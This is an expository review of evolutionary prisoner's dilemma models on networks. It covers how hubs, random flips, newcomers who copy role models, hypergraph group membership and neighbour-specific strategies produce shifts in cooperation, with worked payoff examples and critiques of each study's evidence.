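The karate club's network comes from a field study in the early 1970s and links members who met outside the club. At T = 1.4, the club had an intermediate level of cooperation at which it alternated between two arrangements. The table follows five members, numbered as in the standard data set.

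| Member | Links | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 16 | cooperates, earns 16 | cooperates, earns 16 |
| Member 3 | 10 | cooperates, earns 6 | cooperates, earns 10 |
| Administrator | 17 | defects, earns 5.6 | defects, earns 12.6 |
| Member 33 | 12 | defects, earns 4.2 | cooperates, earns 4 |
| Member 31 | 4 | defects, earns 2.8 | cooperates, earns 3 |

In round A, the administrator has four cooperating neighbours and earns slightly less than member 3. Member 33 and three others are neighbours of both, so they copy member 3 and become cooperators. Member 31 copies another cooperator, member 2, who earns 8.

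All five new cooperators are neighbours of the administrator, whose payoff rises by 5 × 1.4 to 12.6. Member 3 gains only four cooperating neighbours and earns 10. The five therefore copy the administrator and defect again, which returns the club to round A. The number of cooperators alternates between 18 and 23 of the 34 members. The instructor's neighbours never switch, because no payoff they can see is higher than the instructor's 16.

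The cycle requires that member 3 and the administrator are not linked. A link between them would add 1.4 to the administrator's payoff in round A, raising it to 7, above member 3's 6. Member 33 and the three others would then keep defecting, and the cycle would stop.

A flip by a minor player can also stop it. If member 31 flips to cooperation in round A, the administrator again earns 7, so the other four stay defectors. Member 31 keeps cooperating because member 2 now earns 9. The club then stays this way until the next flip.

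The effect of the administrator switching to cooperation depends on the round. In round A, the administrator would earn 4 as a cooperator, less than the 5.6 that member 33 would then earn by defecting. The administrator returns to defection in the next round, and only one member with two links behaves differently from before. In round B, the administrator would earn 9 as a cooperator, and cooperation spreads through the whole club almost at once.

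The cycle also depends on everyone updating at the same time. If one member updated at a time, member 31 would eventually copy member 2 while the administrator's payoff was still low. The club would then settle into the same fixed arrangement as after member 31's flip. The steps between levels don't require such cycles, but the simulations don't show how many of the levels would remain under a different order of updating.

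### Which flips matter

Holme and colleagues then tested single flips on a large network. They chose four moments with different levels of cooperation. From each moment, they let the population run without random flips, changed one player's strategy, waited for the population to settle, and compared the new level of cooperation with the old one.

Only a few players could move the population to another level of cooperation. At each moment, the ten players whose flips had the largest effects all had at least 111 links. Having many links did not guarantee a large effect, since on average only 5.5 of the ten best-connected players were among these ten. A hub's influence therefore also depends on the current arrangement of cooperators and defectors, as the administrator's does in the karate club.

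A single flip could move cooperation from any one level to some levels but not others. Around round 8,250, one flip took cooperation from about 65% to about 35%. Without any flips, the share of cooperators moved by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### Few links among the top hubs

Holme and colleagues propose two conditions for steps and spikes. Degrees must be very unequal, so that one player's change can affect many others. The top hubs must also have few links to one another, because otherwise they would all adopt the same strategy and most other players would follow them.

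The online networks meet the second condition. On Pussokram, each of the ten best-connected players had on average 1.6 links to the other nine. When Holme and colleagues shuffled the links while keeping every player's degree, this average rose to 6.0. It rose from 1.8 to 4.9 on the email network, but only from 1.2 to 1.9 on Nioki. Simulations on the shuffled networks still produced spikes, but no steps, which is good evidence that the arrangement of links matters as well as the degrees. Because shuffling also changes links other than those among hubs, Holme and colleagues also changed the hub links directly.

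For this test, Holme and colleagues used Barabási–Albert networks of 20,000 players, in which each newcomer brought three links, with T = 1.4 and a flip rate of 1 in 1,000. When they removed all links among the ten biggest hubs, the runs looked most like those on the real networks. When they removed the links among the top 100, steps became so frequent that separate levels were no longer visible. When they linked all of the top ten to one another, the steps vanished and the spikes became larger and longer. They compared sample runs by eye, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't measure how many links among hubs are too many for steps to appear.

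Other studies differ on whether links between hubs help cooperation. Li and colleagues studied scale-free networks in which hubs with at least 50 links had on average more than 100 players between them, compared with about one in Barabási–Albert networks. At T = 2 and a mean degree of 8, cooperation died out on these networks but stayed at about 40% on the Barabási–Albert ones. Cooperation also fell when Poncela and colleagues broke up the links between hubs.

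However, according to *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014), Rong and colleagues found that links among hubs promoted defection, while isolated hubs could keep cooperators from dying out. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) also reports that direct links between hubs make cooperation fragile.

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of T. *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008) notes that isolating hubs raised cooperation at very high T but lowered it at moderate T when copying was noisy. Linked hubs tend to adopt the same strategy, so cooperation is high if they cooperate and low or absent if they defect. Unlinked hubs can keep opposite strategies, so average cooperation may be lower but neither strategy disappears easily. This would explain why isolating hubs can reduce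 cooperation and still help it survive.

### One influential player

A single influential player can also cause sudden drops. In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, Kim, Trusina and colleagues (2002) placed 1,024 players on a square lattice with eight neighbours each. About a fifth of the players could also copy one special player, who played only with its own neighbours. Payoffs were averaged over neighbours, and each player copied whoever had the highest payoff among those it could copy.

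At T = 1.3, the share of cooperators held steady at about 76% without the special player. With the special player, it repeatedly collapsed and then recovered within several rounds. If the special player defects and seven of its eight neighbours cooperate, it averages 7 × 1.3/8, or 1.14. A cooperator can average at most 1, so the special player's followers copy it and defect. With six cooperating neighbours, the special player averages only 0.98, less than a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

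The neighbours also copy the special player, which wipes out its payoff and lets cooperation recover. The time between collapses was typically about 8 rounds, with a second typical length of about 1,000 rounds when the lattice had some random long-range links. Collapses were rarer and milder when players did not all update at the same time.

### Newcomers who copy a role model

Much larger swings occur when the links change. Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, simulated a population of 100 players who never change strategy. At each step, a newcomer joins and a random player leaves with all its links. Players play the benefit-and-cost version of the game with all their neighbours.

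The newcomer picks a role model, choosing each player with probability proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of that player's payoff. At δ = 0.01, an extra payoff of 70 doubles a player's chance. The newcomer adopts the role model's strategy, but one time in 10,000 it takes the opposite one. It links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.

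In one example with b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, the population switched repeatedly between all cooperators and all defectors. A defector who joins a dense network of cooperators collects b from each of them and gives up nothing. Newcomers therefore often pick that defector, and defection spreads quickly. The network falls apart only after defectors have taken over.

The delay arises because the number of links changes gradually. When everyone defects, all payoffs are zero and newcomers choose role models at random. If the average player has k links, a newcomer adds about p + qk links and the departing player removes about k. These numbers are equal when k = p/(1 − q), which is 4 in the example. When cooperators dominate, players with many links earn more, so newcomers copy them more often and the network becomes denser.

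Recovery starts slowly, because a lone cooperator has the lowest payoff in the population. If a newcomer happens to copy it and link to it, the two earn more than the surrounding defectors. More newcomers then copy them, and cooperation and the number of links grow together.

### Why prosperity and instability go together

Cavaliere and colleagues measured prosperity as the percentage of a fully linked cooperator network's total payoff that the population earned. With p = 0.6 and b/c = 3, they varied q, the newcomer's chance of linking to each of the role model's neighbours.

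At q = 0.6, cooperators formed several separate groups that defectors could not easily reach. Transitions were about 100 times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75, but cooperators had few partners and earned little. At higher q, cooperators had more partners, but each invading defector also had more cooperators to exploit. Prosperity peaked near the q at which transitions were most frequent. At q close to 1, the network resembled a well-mixed population, where defectors usually dominated and prosperity was low.

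Prosperity and instability rise together because both depend on the number of links. Instability does not itself make the population richer, and every transition to defection reduces its income.

For weak selection, large populations and rare random reversals, Cavaliere and colleagues derived a condition for cooperators to be in the majority on average:

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q)

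With N = 100 and q = 0.85, ν is 15 and b/c only has to exceed 1.07 for cooperation to be favoured. At b/c = 3, the formula favours cooperation up to a q of about 0.993. It predicts that prosperity keeps rising with q, so it does not reproduce the peak at intermediate q. That peak appears only when selection is strong enough for cooperation to change the network's structure.

Changing how newcomers choose their links can alter these results. In *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation*, Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2020) modelled newcomers who tried to avoid defectors but could not identify them reliably. The population still switched between all cooperators and all defectors. Under weak selection, cooperation was most common when newcomers accepted links readily, even though they often linked to defectors, but under strong selection it was most common when they were selective.

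*Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) let linking habits evolve as well. Newcomers could inherit a tendency to link to strangers, which helps them in a cooperative population because most strangers cooperate. The tendency therefore spread, which mixed the population and caused cooperation to collapse. Populations then spent more and more time near zero cooperation.

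A cost for each link could prevent this collapse when cooperators divided a fixed benefit among their neighbours, but not when they gave each neighbour a fixed benefit, as in the model by Cavaliere and colleagues. The repeated recoveries in that model may therefore depend on the assumption that linking habits stay fixed.

### Feedback from payoffs to group membership

In *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found swings in a model where payoffs determine how many groups each player may join. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two players, and here each link represents a group. The simulations began with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, in 300 random groups of three.

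Each cooperator contributes 1 to every group it belongs to. The total in each group is multiplied by r and shared equally among all members, including defectors. At each step, one player compares itself with a random member of its groups and may copy it under the Fermi rule with α = 1. Another player then adjusts its memberships.

A player can belong to at most a times its payoff groups, but always belongs to at least one. With a payoff of 5, it can belong to up to four groups at a = 0.8 but only one at a = 0.2. Players tend to leave groups that give them low payoffs and join groups that give high ones. If a group contains only defectors for 1,000 steps, it dissolves and a new one replaces it, with members drawn mainly from the players with the highest payoffs.

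The results depended on both a and r:

| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| a = 0.2, r from 3 to 6 | About one group per player. Cooperation rises with r and fluctuates irregularly |
| a = 0.5, r = 3 | About 40% cooperation in a sparse network |
| a = 0.5, r = 4 | High cooperation, more than 30 groups per player, and no further change |
| a = 0.5, larger r | Strong fluctuations, after which cooperation falls to almost zero |
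| a = 0.6, r = 6 | Repeated swings |
| a = 0.8, r from 3 to 6 | Repeated swings, but no lasting cooperation |

During a swing, cooperation raises payoffs, which players use to join more groups. Cooperators then meet more defectors, so cooperation declines. Payoffs fall, players have to leave groups, and the network becomes sparse. Small clusters of cooperators survive there, earn high payoffs and start to expand again.

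Group size probably adds to this feedback. The number of groups stays at 300, so if players belong to three groups each, the average group has ten members. At r = 4, a cooperator in a group of three gets back 1.33 from its own contribution of 1, so it gains by contributing. In a group of ten it gets back only 0.4. When players join more groups, they therefore also reduce what a cooperator gets back from its own contribution. In a group of any size, though, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator.

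Yao and colleagues plotted the number of cooperators against the average number of groups per player, and the population traced clockwise loops. They also measured spectral entropy, which is low when a few frequencies account for most of the variation in a series, and found low values in much of the range where the two strategies coexisted. This is weaker evidence than the loops because it covers only 5,000 steps, in which each player updates its strategy about five times. A slow drift over such a short period would also give a low value.

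### What sets off each kind of jump

On the real contact networks, random flips set off the steps, and the arrangement of hubs determines which levels the population can reach. The collapses around the single influential player have another cause, since the average waiting time between them approached a finite limit as Kim and colleagues lowered the flip rate. Flips were needed only to stop the population from repeating a fixed cycle.

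In the newcomer model, rare reversals of strategy reintroduce whichever strategy has disappeared, and the links that newcomers copy determine whether it spreads. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) removed these reversals and placed a single defector among cooperators. The defector failed over a wide range of q, but the risk of collapse rose steeply beyond a threshold. Unsuccessful defectors took longer to disappear as q approached the threshold, which could serve as a warning sign. After a collapse, reintroducing one cooperator never guaranteed that cooperation would recover.

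The swings on hypergraphs need no reversals, because changes in payoffs and group membership drive them. These swings can last a long time but are not permanent, because the population can reach total defection during a decline, and that is an absorbing state in this model. System-wide shifts can even occur without random flips or changing links if players can treat each neighbour differently.

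## One strategy per neighbour: three regimes

In nearly all the models so far, a player treats all its neighbours alike. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues consider this reasonable for bacteria but not for people, who may help one colleague and take advantage of another. In their model, each player has a separate strategy for each neighbour. In each round, a player with four neighbours can therefore behave in 16 ways instead of two.

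The main simulations used 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4, on scale-free and Erdős–Rényi networks. Such a network has about 2,000 links and so about 4,000 strategies, one for each end of each link. Payoffs follow the benefit-and-cost version and are averaged over each player's links.

### Copying how the best neighbour behaved

After each round, all players update together. A player looks for the neighbour with the highest average payoff and takes note of how that neighbour treated it. If this best neighbour cooperated with the player, the player may switch to cooperation on any link where it currently defects. If the best neighbour defected, the player may switch to defection wherever it currently cooperates. Each of these links switches with probability

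p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/α))

where Δ = (best neighbour's average payoff − own average payoff)/b

This is the Fermi formula, but dividing the payoffs by b changes the meaning of the noise α. An α of 0.048 corresponds to a payoff difference of 0.24 at b = 5 and about 1.7 at b = 36. Values of α from this model are therefore not comparable with those from models that don't divide payoffs by b.

The player copies only what its best neighbour did to it, which may not be what made that neighbour successful. Suppose Ana is Ben's best neighbour. She cooperates with him but gets most of her payoff by defecting against everyone else. Ben then becomes more likely to cooperate.

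Ben may also apply what he copied to all his other neighbours. If Ana defects against Ben, he may defect against Cleo in the next round, even if Cleo has always cooperated with him. One player's treatment of another can spread through the network this way.

### A worked update

Suppose that b = 5, c = 1 and α = 0.048. A player has four neighbours and currently cooperates with two of them.

| Neighbour | Player's strategy | Neighbour's strategy | Player's payoff |
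|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 4 |
| 2 | C | D | −1 |
| 3 | D | C | 5 |
| 4 | D | D | 0 |

The player's payoffs add up to 8, so its average payoff is 2. If neighbour 2 is the best neighbour and averages 3, then Δ = (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Neighbour 2 defected, so each of the player's two cooperative links turns to defection with probability 0.985. Both turn in 97% of cases, and the player then defects against everyone.

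If neighbour 2 averages only 2.1, Δ falls to 0.02 and each link's probability of switching falls to 0.60. Both links then switch in 36% of cases, one in 48%, and neither in 16%, so the player still treats its neighbours differently after the update in 64% of cases.

If neighbour 3 were the best neighbour instead, again with an average of 3, the player would almost certainly cooperate with all four neighbours, including the two who defect against it. This is because neighbour 3 cooperated. If the neighbours kept their strategies, the player's average would fall from 2 to 1.5.

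All the links that switch in one update switch to the same strategy. A player who treats everyone alike can therefore become mixed only if some of its links switch and others don't, which is likely only when the payoff difference is small compared with the noise. As α approaches zero, p approaches 0 or 1, so any player with a higher-earning neighbour adopts one strategy towards everyone. Apart from ties, the model then comes close to the rule of copying the best neighbour with a single strategy per player.

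### Three measures

Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues took three measurements over the last 2,000 steps of each run and averaged them over ten networks for each combination of b/c and α.

Average cooperation is the share of neighbours each player cooperates with, averaged over all players and then over time. Every player counts equally, whatever its degree. In the seven-player network, if Ana cooperated with all six neighbours and everyone else defected, average cooperation would be 1/7, or 14%, even though six of the 14 strategies would be cooperative.

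The second measure is the standard deviation of the cooperation share over time.

The third is the link strategy index, which shows how mixed a player's strategies are. For a player who cooperates with k_C of its k neighbours and defects against the other k_D, it is

1 − |k_D − k_C| / k

The index is 0 for a player who treats all its neighbours alike and 1 for a player who cooperates with exactly half of them. The player in the worked example starts at 1. Its index falls to 0.5 if one of its two cooperative links turns to defection, and to 0 if both do.

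### Takeover, shifts and maturation

Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues examined three points in detail, with one run for each on a scale-free network. They plotted the total share of cooperation and the share of neighbours with whom each of the 100 best-connected players cooperated.

| Point | b/c | α | Total cooperation | The 100 best-connected players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.048 | Defection takes over | Soon stop changing |
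| B | 5 | 0.048 | The majority alternates between cooperation and defection | Keep changing throughout |
| C | 36 | 0.03 | Cooperation takes over after long fluctuations | Change rapidly at first, then settle |

At point A, a player gains too little from cooperating neighbours to make up for the cost of cooperating. Defection spreads until nobody cooperates, which is an absorbing state.

At point B, both strategies survive. The majority alternates between cooperation and defection for periods of varying length. The best-connected players never stop changing. The fluctuations persisted in runs of about a million steps.

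At point C, cooperators are ahead early on, but the overall level of cooperation fluctuates for a long time before defection disappears. In the early rounds, the best-connected players often change strategy, cooperating with some neighbours and defecting against others. Later, each settles on cooperating with all its neighbours. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues call this process maturation and report that the population always reached full cooperation in this regime if more than 10% of the ties were cooperative at the start.

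Maturation at point C is therefore part of a takeover by cooperators, and it does not occur at point B, where the two strategies coexist. In the simulations, players matured in runs where one strategy disappeared and never matured in runs where both survived. The paper's abstract lists coexistence, system-wide shifts and maturation together, which could wrongly suggest that a single population goes through all three.

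Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues compare their results with the rule b/c > k, using the mean degree for k. On their maps, defection gives way to the other regimes at a b/c of about 4, the mean degree. They describe the coexistence regime as preserving cooperation at "strongly unfavorable" ratios, but point B has a b/c of 5, above that threshold. The rule is only a rough point of comparison for this model.

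### How large the shifts are

The shifts at point B are modest compared with those in some other models. On the map of standard deviations, the colour scale is labelled only up to 0.04. If the cooperation share varied around one half with a standard deviation of 0.04, it would be between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. The majority would change often, but a large minority would always play the other strategy.

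By comparison, the karate club's two-round cycle between 18 and 23 cooperators has a standard deviation of 0.07. In the newcomer model by Cavaliere and colleagues, the population swings between all cooperators and all defectors. The values on the map are averages over ten networks, so individual runs may have had larger swings.

We would expect a standard deviation of 0.04 if the 1,000 players formed about 156 independent groups of about six, each cooperating half the time. We cannot tell from this number whether a few hubs and their neighbours or many small clusters are responsible.

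Players are also less mixed than the model allows. Even where mixed strategies are most common, most players seem to treat all their neighbours alike at any given moment. The labels for the link strategy index go up to only 0.05. If every mixed player had four neighbours and treated one differently from the rest, an average of 0.05 would mean that one player in ten was mixed.

### What the simulations show about the cause

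Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues attribute the coexistence regime directly to players' freedom to treat neighbours differently. Their evidence is that the index and the standard deviation are both highest where the two strategies coexist. But the index has to be zero once everyone cooperates or everyone defects, because there is then only one strategy to copy. Under this rule, some mixing is likely wherever both strategies survive, whether the mixing causes the coexistence or results from it.

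The payoffs suggest a way in which the shifts could arise. Suppose for simplicity that each player treats all its neighbours alike. If a share f of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, it averages bf − c. If a share g of a defector's neighbours cooperate, it averages bg. The cooperator earns more when

f − g > c/b

At point A, the cooperator's share of cooperating neighbours must be 40 percentage points higher than the defector's, compared with 20 points at B and less than 3 at C. As in the networks that Epperlein and Švígler constructed, defectors do well only while they have cooperators to exploit. Once their neighbours defect too, g falls, and surviving groups of cooperators can expand again.

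How far defection spreads depends on players' degrees. Suppose a player with k neighbours has just copied a defecting neighbour, and its other k − 1 neighbours still cooperate. Its average payoff is now b(k − 1)/k. If those cooperators also have neighbours who are surrounded entirely by cooperators and so earn b − c, they will copy the new defector only if b(k − 1)/k > b − c, that is, if k > b/c.

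Players with more than b/c neighbours can therefore pass defection on, while those with fewer usually stop it. In a large Barabási–Albert network with a mean degree of 4, about half the players have enough neighbours to pass it on at point A, about one in seven at point B, and about four in 1,000 at point C. This fits the order of the three regimes, and it would allow outbreaks at point B to spread through well-connected players and stop among the others. However, this estimate ignores noise and applies only while defection is spreading through a mostly cooperative population.

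### Where separate strategies make a difference

This explanation holds even if players treat all their neighbours the same. To see what a separate strategy for each neighbour adds, we can follow a single defector under the rule at point B. Let b = 5 and c = 1, and suppose that everyone has four neighbours, the network has no short cycles, and everyone else cooperates.

The defector earns 5. Its four neighbours earn 2.75 each, so they all copy it and almost certainly defect on every link in the next round. They then earn 3.75 each, from three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, while the first defector earns nothing.

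Defection then stops spreading. The cooperators next to the new defectors earn 2.75, but their best neighbours are other cooperators, who earn 4. Each new defector earns 3.75 and its best neighbour is a cooperator who earns 2.75, so it switches each of its links to cooperation with a probability of only 1.5% per step.

Once the player starts cooperating on one link to a cooperator, its average payoff falls to 3.5 and that neighbour's rises to 4. The player's best neighbour now earns more than it does and cooperates with it, so each of the player's remaining links switches to cooperation with probability 0.89. A new defector takes about 20 steps on average to start cooperating with most of its neighbours. If it had to change its whole strategy at once, with the same probability of 1.5% per step, it would take about 65 steps.

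In this example, separate strategies let cooperation recover about three times as fast, but defection would spread and retreat even without them. On a real network, separate strategies might change the length of a shift or keep cooperation from dying out before it recovers, but nobody has shown that either happens at point B.

The example usually ends with two linked defectors who never change. Once three of the first defector's four neighbours have returned to cooperation, it and the fourth neighbour each earn 3.75, more than any of their cooperating neighbours. Each one's highest-earning neighbour is then the other defector, so both keep defecting however noisy the copying is. Both strategies can therefore persist under this rule without anyone switching. But on a network with unequal degrees, a cooperating hub could break up the pair. If it had more than 20 neighbours, only one of them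 a defector, it would earn more than 3.75 and its defecting neighbour would probably copy it.

Hubs may also help synchronise changes. A hub whose neighbours nearly all cooperate can be the best neighbour of many players at once, and each may copy its behaviour on several links in the same step. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues found stronger fluctuations on scale-free networks than on random ones, which fits this idea, but they did not test it by changing the hubs.

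### Other models with neighbour-specific strategies

Several other models let players treat neighbours differently but produce steady results. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (Wardil and da Silva, 2010), everyone plays with everyone else. A player compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent earned more, the player may copy the strategy the opponent used against it, but only on the link where the player earns the least.

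Mutual cooperation can never break down under this rule. A player can copy defection only from an opponent who defects against it, so at least one of its links yields a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. The player changes its strategy on such a link, so a cooperator who copies defection stops cooperating with someone who exploits it and keeps its cooperative partnerships.

When half of all strategies were cooperative at the start, about a quarter of the links began with cooperation on both sides. With 100 players updating one at a time, cooperation settled near 25%. When 40 players updated together, cooperation fell at first and then slowly took over. Wardil and da Silva found no lasting swings in cooperation in either case, so having a separate strategy for each neighbour does not produce them on its own.

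*Interactive diversity promotes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Su, 2016) used a rule closer to that of Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues. For each link, a player picks a random neighbour and may copy the strategy that neighbour used against it, with a probability given by the payoff-gap rule. Each player's payoff is summed over its links. On scale-free networks with a small temptation to defect, cooperators and defectors coexisted, whereas cooperators took over when each player had a single strategy.

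Su explains this with two linked hubs that also share ten neighbours. One hub has 60 neighbours and starts as a defector, and the other has 40 and starts as a cooperator. At T = 1.19 and S = −0.19, cooperation takes over if each player uses the same strategy with all its neighbours, for the same reason as in Li and colleagues' simulation of linked hubs.

With a separate strategy for each neighbour, the defecting hub can cooperate with some neighbours and still defect against others. The neighbours it cooperates with cooperate in return, which raises its payoff. In one typical outcome, it ends up cooperating with about 40 of its 60 neighbours. It then earns as much as the other hub, so it no longer has a richer neighbour to copy, and defection survives on its remaining links. About 80% of strategies are cooperative in the end.

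This mechanism is unlikely to explain the results at point B, because it relies on adding payoffs. If payoffs were averaged, a hub with cooperation on 40 of its 60 links and mutual defection on the rest would earn two thirds as much as a hub with cooperation on all its links, so it would still have a reason to copy that hub. The mechanism also leads to a steady mixture of strategies.

*Evolutionary dynamics drives role specialization in a community of players* (2020) studies a mix of players who can use a different strategy with each neighbour and players who use a single strategy with all of them. The single-strategy players tended to become either cooperators or defectors, while the others separated clusters of cooperators from clusters of defectors by playing both strategies.

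### Passing on a neighbour's treatment

*Interactive diversity disrupts cyclic dominance but maintains cooperation in spatial social dilemma* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct comparison, because the population in its model can oscillate even when players don't use a separate strategy for each neighbour. Players can also abstain, which gives both partners a payoff of 0.3. At T = 1.7, defectors exploit cooperators, players among defectors earn more by abstaining than by defecting, and cooperators earn more together than by abstaining, so each strategy can replace another in a cycle.

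The simulations used 90,000 players with four neighbours each. Some players had one strategy for everyone, and the rest had a separate strategy for each neighbour. When a player of the second kind updated its strategy towards a neighbour, it could copy how that neighbour had treated it or how someone else had treated it. Jia and colleagues varied how often players copied someone else.

On a small-world network, which is a regular network with some links rearranged at random, the three strategies oscillated strongly when each player used one strategy with all neighbours. When some players had a separate strategy for each neighbour and copied only the neighbour each strategy was used with, the strong oscillations disappeared once these players made up about 9% of the population. If they instead passed on the treatment they received from others 80% of the time, strong oscillations still occurred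 when they made up 30%. When everyone had separate strategies, strong oscillations disappeared however often players passed on others' treatment.

In this model, having a separate strategy for each neighbour therefore reduced the oscillations, while treating one neighbour the way another had treated the player strengthened them. In the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, a player with four neighbours copies the best neighbour's behaviour on all four links, so it treats the other three the way the best one treated it. This copying may contribute more to the shifts at point B than separate strategies do.

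The comparison is limited because the oscillations in the model with abstention come from a cycle of three strategies, and every player in that model has the same number of neighbours. Jia and colleagues also counted an oscillation as strong only if its standard deviation was above about 0.05, so the shifts at point B might not qualify. Still, the results show that separate strategies and passing on treatment can have opposite effects, so we cannot tell from a simulation that introduces both at once which of them matters.

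### Do single strategies lead only to stationary states?

When each player has a single strategy, the network does not always settle into a stationary arrangement of permanent cooperators and permanent defectors, although Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues state that it generally does. In single-strategy simulations by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, almost all players on random networks kept switching at intermediate T. Floría and colleagues proved that such switching can last forever in the two-hub network, and describe the division into fixed and switching players as a generic feature of the payoff-gap rule.

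The claim could instead mean that the total share of cooperation is stationary. Both of those results fit this reading, since the total stayed nearly constant while individuals switched. But the total can also shift when each player has one strategy. Holme and colleagues found that random flips drove jumps between levels of cooperation on real contact networks.

The collapses that Kim and colleagues observed are an even closer comparison, because their players also averaged their payoffs and copied the best neighbour. Cooperation collapsed repeatedly even when the influential player always defected, so the collapses did not depend on that player changing strategy. Their network was unusual, however, because many of the links to the influential player ran one way. Players on those links could copy the influential player, and their encounters with it affected their own payoffs but not its payoff.

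In its narrowest form, the claim is only about the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues. They report that when each player used one strategy for all neighbours, they observed only stationary states, with total cooperation at sufficiently high b/c and total defection when b/c was below the mean degree. This could be correct, but they do not show the results or explain how they changed the copying rule.

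A suitable test would make each player change all its links together, while keeping the payoffs, the networks and the choice of best neighbour the same. At point B, the two versions would often behave almost identically. In the worked example with a payoff difference of 1, both cooperative links switch together in 97% of cases even when each can change separately. The versions differ mainly when payoffs are close or when a player earns more than its best neighbour, as in the slow retreat of the new defectors.

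In another experiment, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues replaced half the population with introspective players, who eventually treat all their neighbours alike. Cooperators and defectors could still coexist, which also raises doubts about whether everyone needs a separate strategy for each neighbour.

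## What moves the boundaries between the regimes

The runs with introspective players are one of several tests of whether the three regimes depend on one set-up. In every test, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues found total defection at low b/c and survival of both strategies at higher b/c. Changing the set-up moved the boundaries between regimes and changed how strongly cooperation fluctuated.

| Condition | Values | Effect on the regimes | Effect on the swings |
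|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Scale-free, Erdős–Rényi | Same three regimes | Stronger on scale-free networks |
| Mean degree | 2, 4, 8, 12 | Boundaries at slightly higher b/c for degree 8 | Larger with more links |
| Players | 100, 1,000, 5,000 | Same three regimes | Slightly smaller at 5,000 |
| Noise α | Up to more than 10 | Same order of regimes | Persist |
| Copying errors | Up to 10% | Hardly any | Hardly any |
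| Introspective players | 5%, 10%, 50% | Full cooperation disappears at 50% | Present at 5% and 10%, not reported at 50% |

The paper supports its results with maps or curves for both kinds of network, mean degree 8, 5,000 players, copying errors and introspection. It gives only a sentence each to mean degrees 2 and 12, 100 players, and α above 1, and does not show how far the boundaries moved in those cases.

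### More links per player

In the simulations, doubling the mean degree from 4 to 8 raised the b/c at which cooperation starts to survive, but by less than the twofold increase implied by the rule b/c > k. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues point out that the rule assumes all nodes have the same degree and the population is much larger than k, and they treat it as necessary but not sufficient for full cooperation.

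Population size cannot explain why the boundary moves less than the rule b/c > k predicts. For 1,000 players with equal degrees, the exact threshold still doubles, from 4.02 at degree 4 to 8.11 at degree 8. Full cooperation may need b/c > k, but the smaller shift means that some cooperators survive at degree 8 when b/c is below 8.

The different update rule is a better explanation. The condition b/c > k comes from a cooperator having one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, which raises its share of cooperating neighbours by 1/k. Doubling k halves this advantage, but the cooperator still needs a lead of c/b.

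In the neighbour-specific model, players look to their highest-earning neighbour. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate averages b − c, however many neighbours it has. A defector can beat this only if more than 1 − c/b of its own neighbours cooperate. At b/c = 5 this threshold is 80%, so a defector with four neighbours needs all four to cooperate, and one with eight needs at least seven. Because the threshold is a share of neighbours, it does not become harsher for cooperators as degrees rise, and a group centred on such a cooperator can survive at a b/c well below k.

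More links still hurt cooperation in other ways. The smallest group in which a cooperator has only cooperating neighbours is nine players at degree 8, compared with five at degree 4. Defection also spreads more easily, because players with more than b/c neighbours can pass it on. At b/c = 5, about one in seven players on a large Barabási–Albert network have that many neighbours when the mean degree is 4, and nearly half do when it is 8. We therefore expect the boundary to rise with the mean degree, but not in proportion to it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

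Players also became more mixed when they had more links. The labels on the map of the link strategy index reach 0.12 at mean degree 8 and 0.05 at mean degree 4. A player who treats one of eight neighbours differently has an index of 0.25, so an average of 0.12 would mean that about half of all players were mixed. Part of the increase comes from the number of links alone. If each link switches with probability 0.95, four links all switch together in 81% of cases, but eight do so in only 66%.

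Swings and mixing therefore increased together, which is consistent with separate strategies causing the swings. But extra links also let each change of behaviour reach more players, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Hubs when payoffs are averaged

The stronger swings on scale-free networks are hard to explain by the influence of hubs, because players here average their payoffs, and averaging removed that influence in simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues.

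Averaging also makes hubs' payoffs less extreme. If half of all players cooperate, a defector with two neighbours has a one in four chance of earning the highest possible payoff, b, because both neighbours must cooperate. For a defector with 20 neighbours, the chance is about one in a million. In a mixed population, the highest earners are therefore usually players with few links.

A hub has many such neighbours, so at least one of them nearly always has a high payoff. The hub copies how this neighbour treated it and may apply that behaviour to all its links in the same round. A single lucky player with two links could therefore change the payoffs of 20 or 50 others. Hubs would then amplify changes that start elsewhere, even though they seldom earn the most.

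Comparing the two kinds of network cannot confirm this, because they differ in more than their hubs. On a large Barabási–Albert network with mean degree 4, half the players have exactly two links, while on an Erdős–Rényi network with the same mean degree, only about a quarter have two or fewer. Players with few links have extreme average payoffs, so having many of them might strengthen the swings even without hubs. A direct test would fix the hubs' strategies and let all other players change theirs.

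### Do the swings survive in large populations?

On scale-free networks with mean degree 8, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues found slightly smaller fluctuations with 5,000 players than with 1,000. The contour that marks large fluctuations is at 0.02 for 5,000 players and 0.03 for 1,000.

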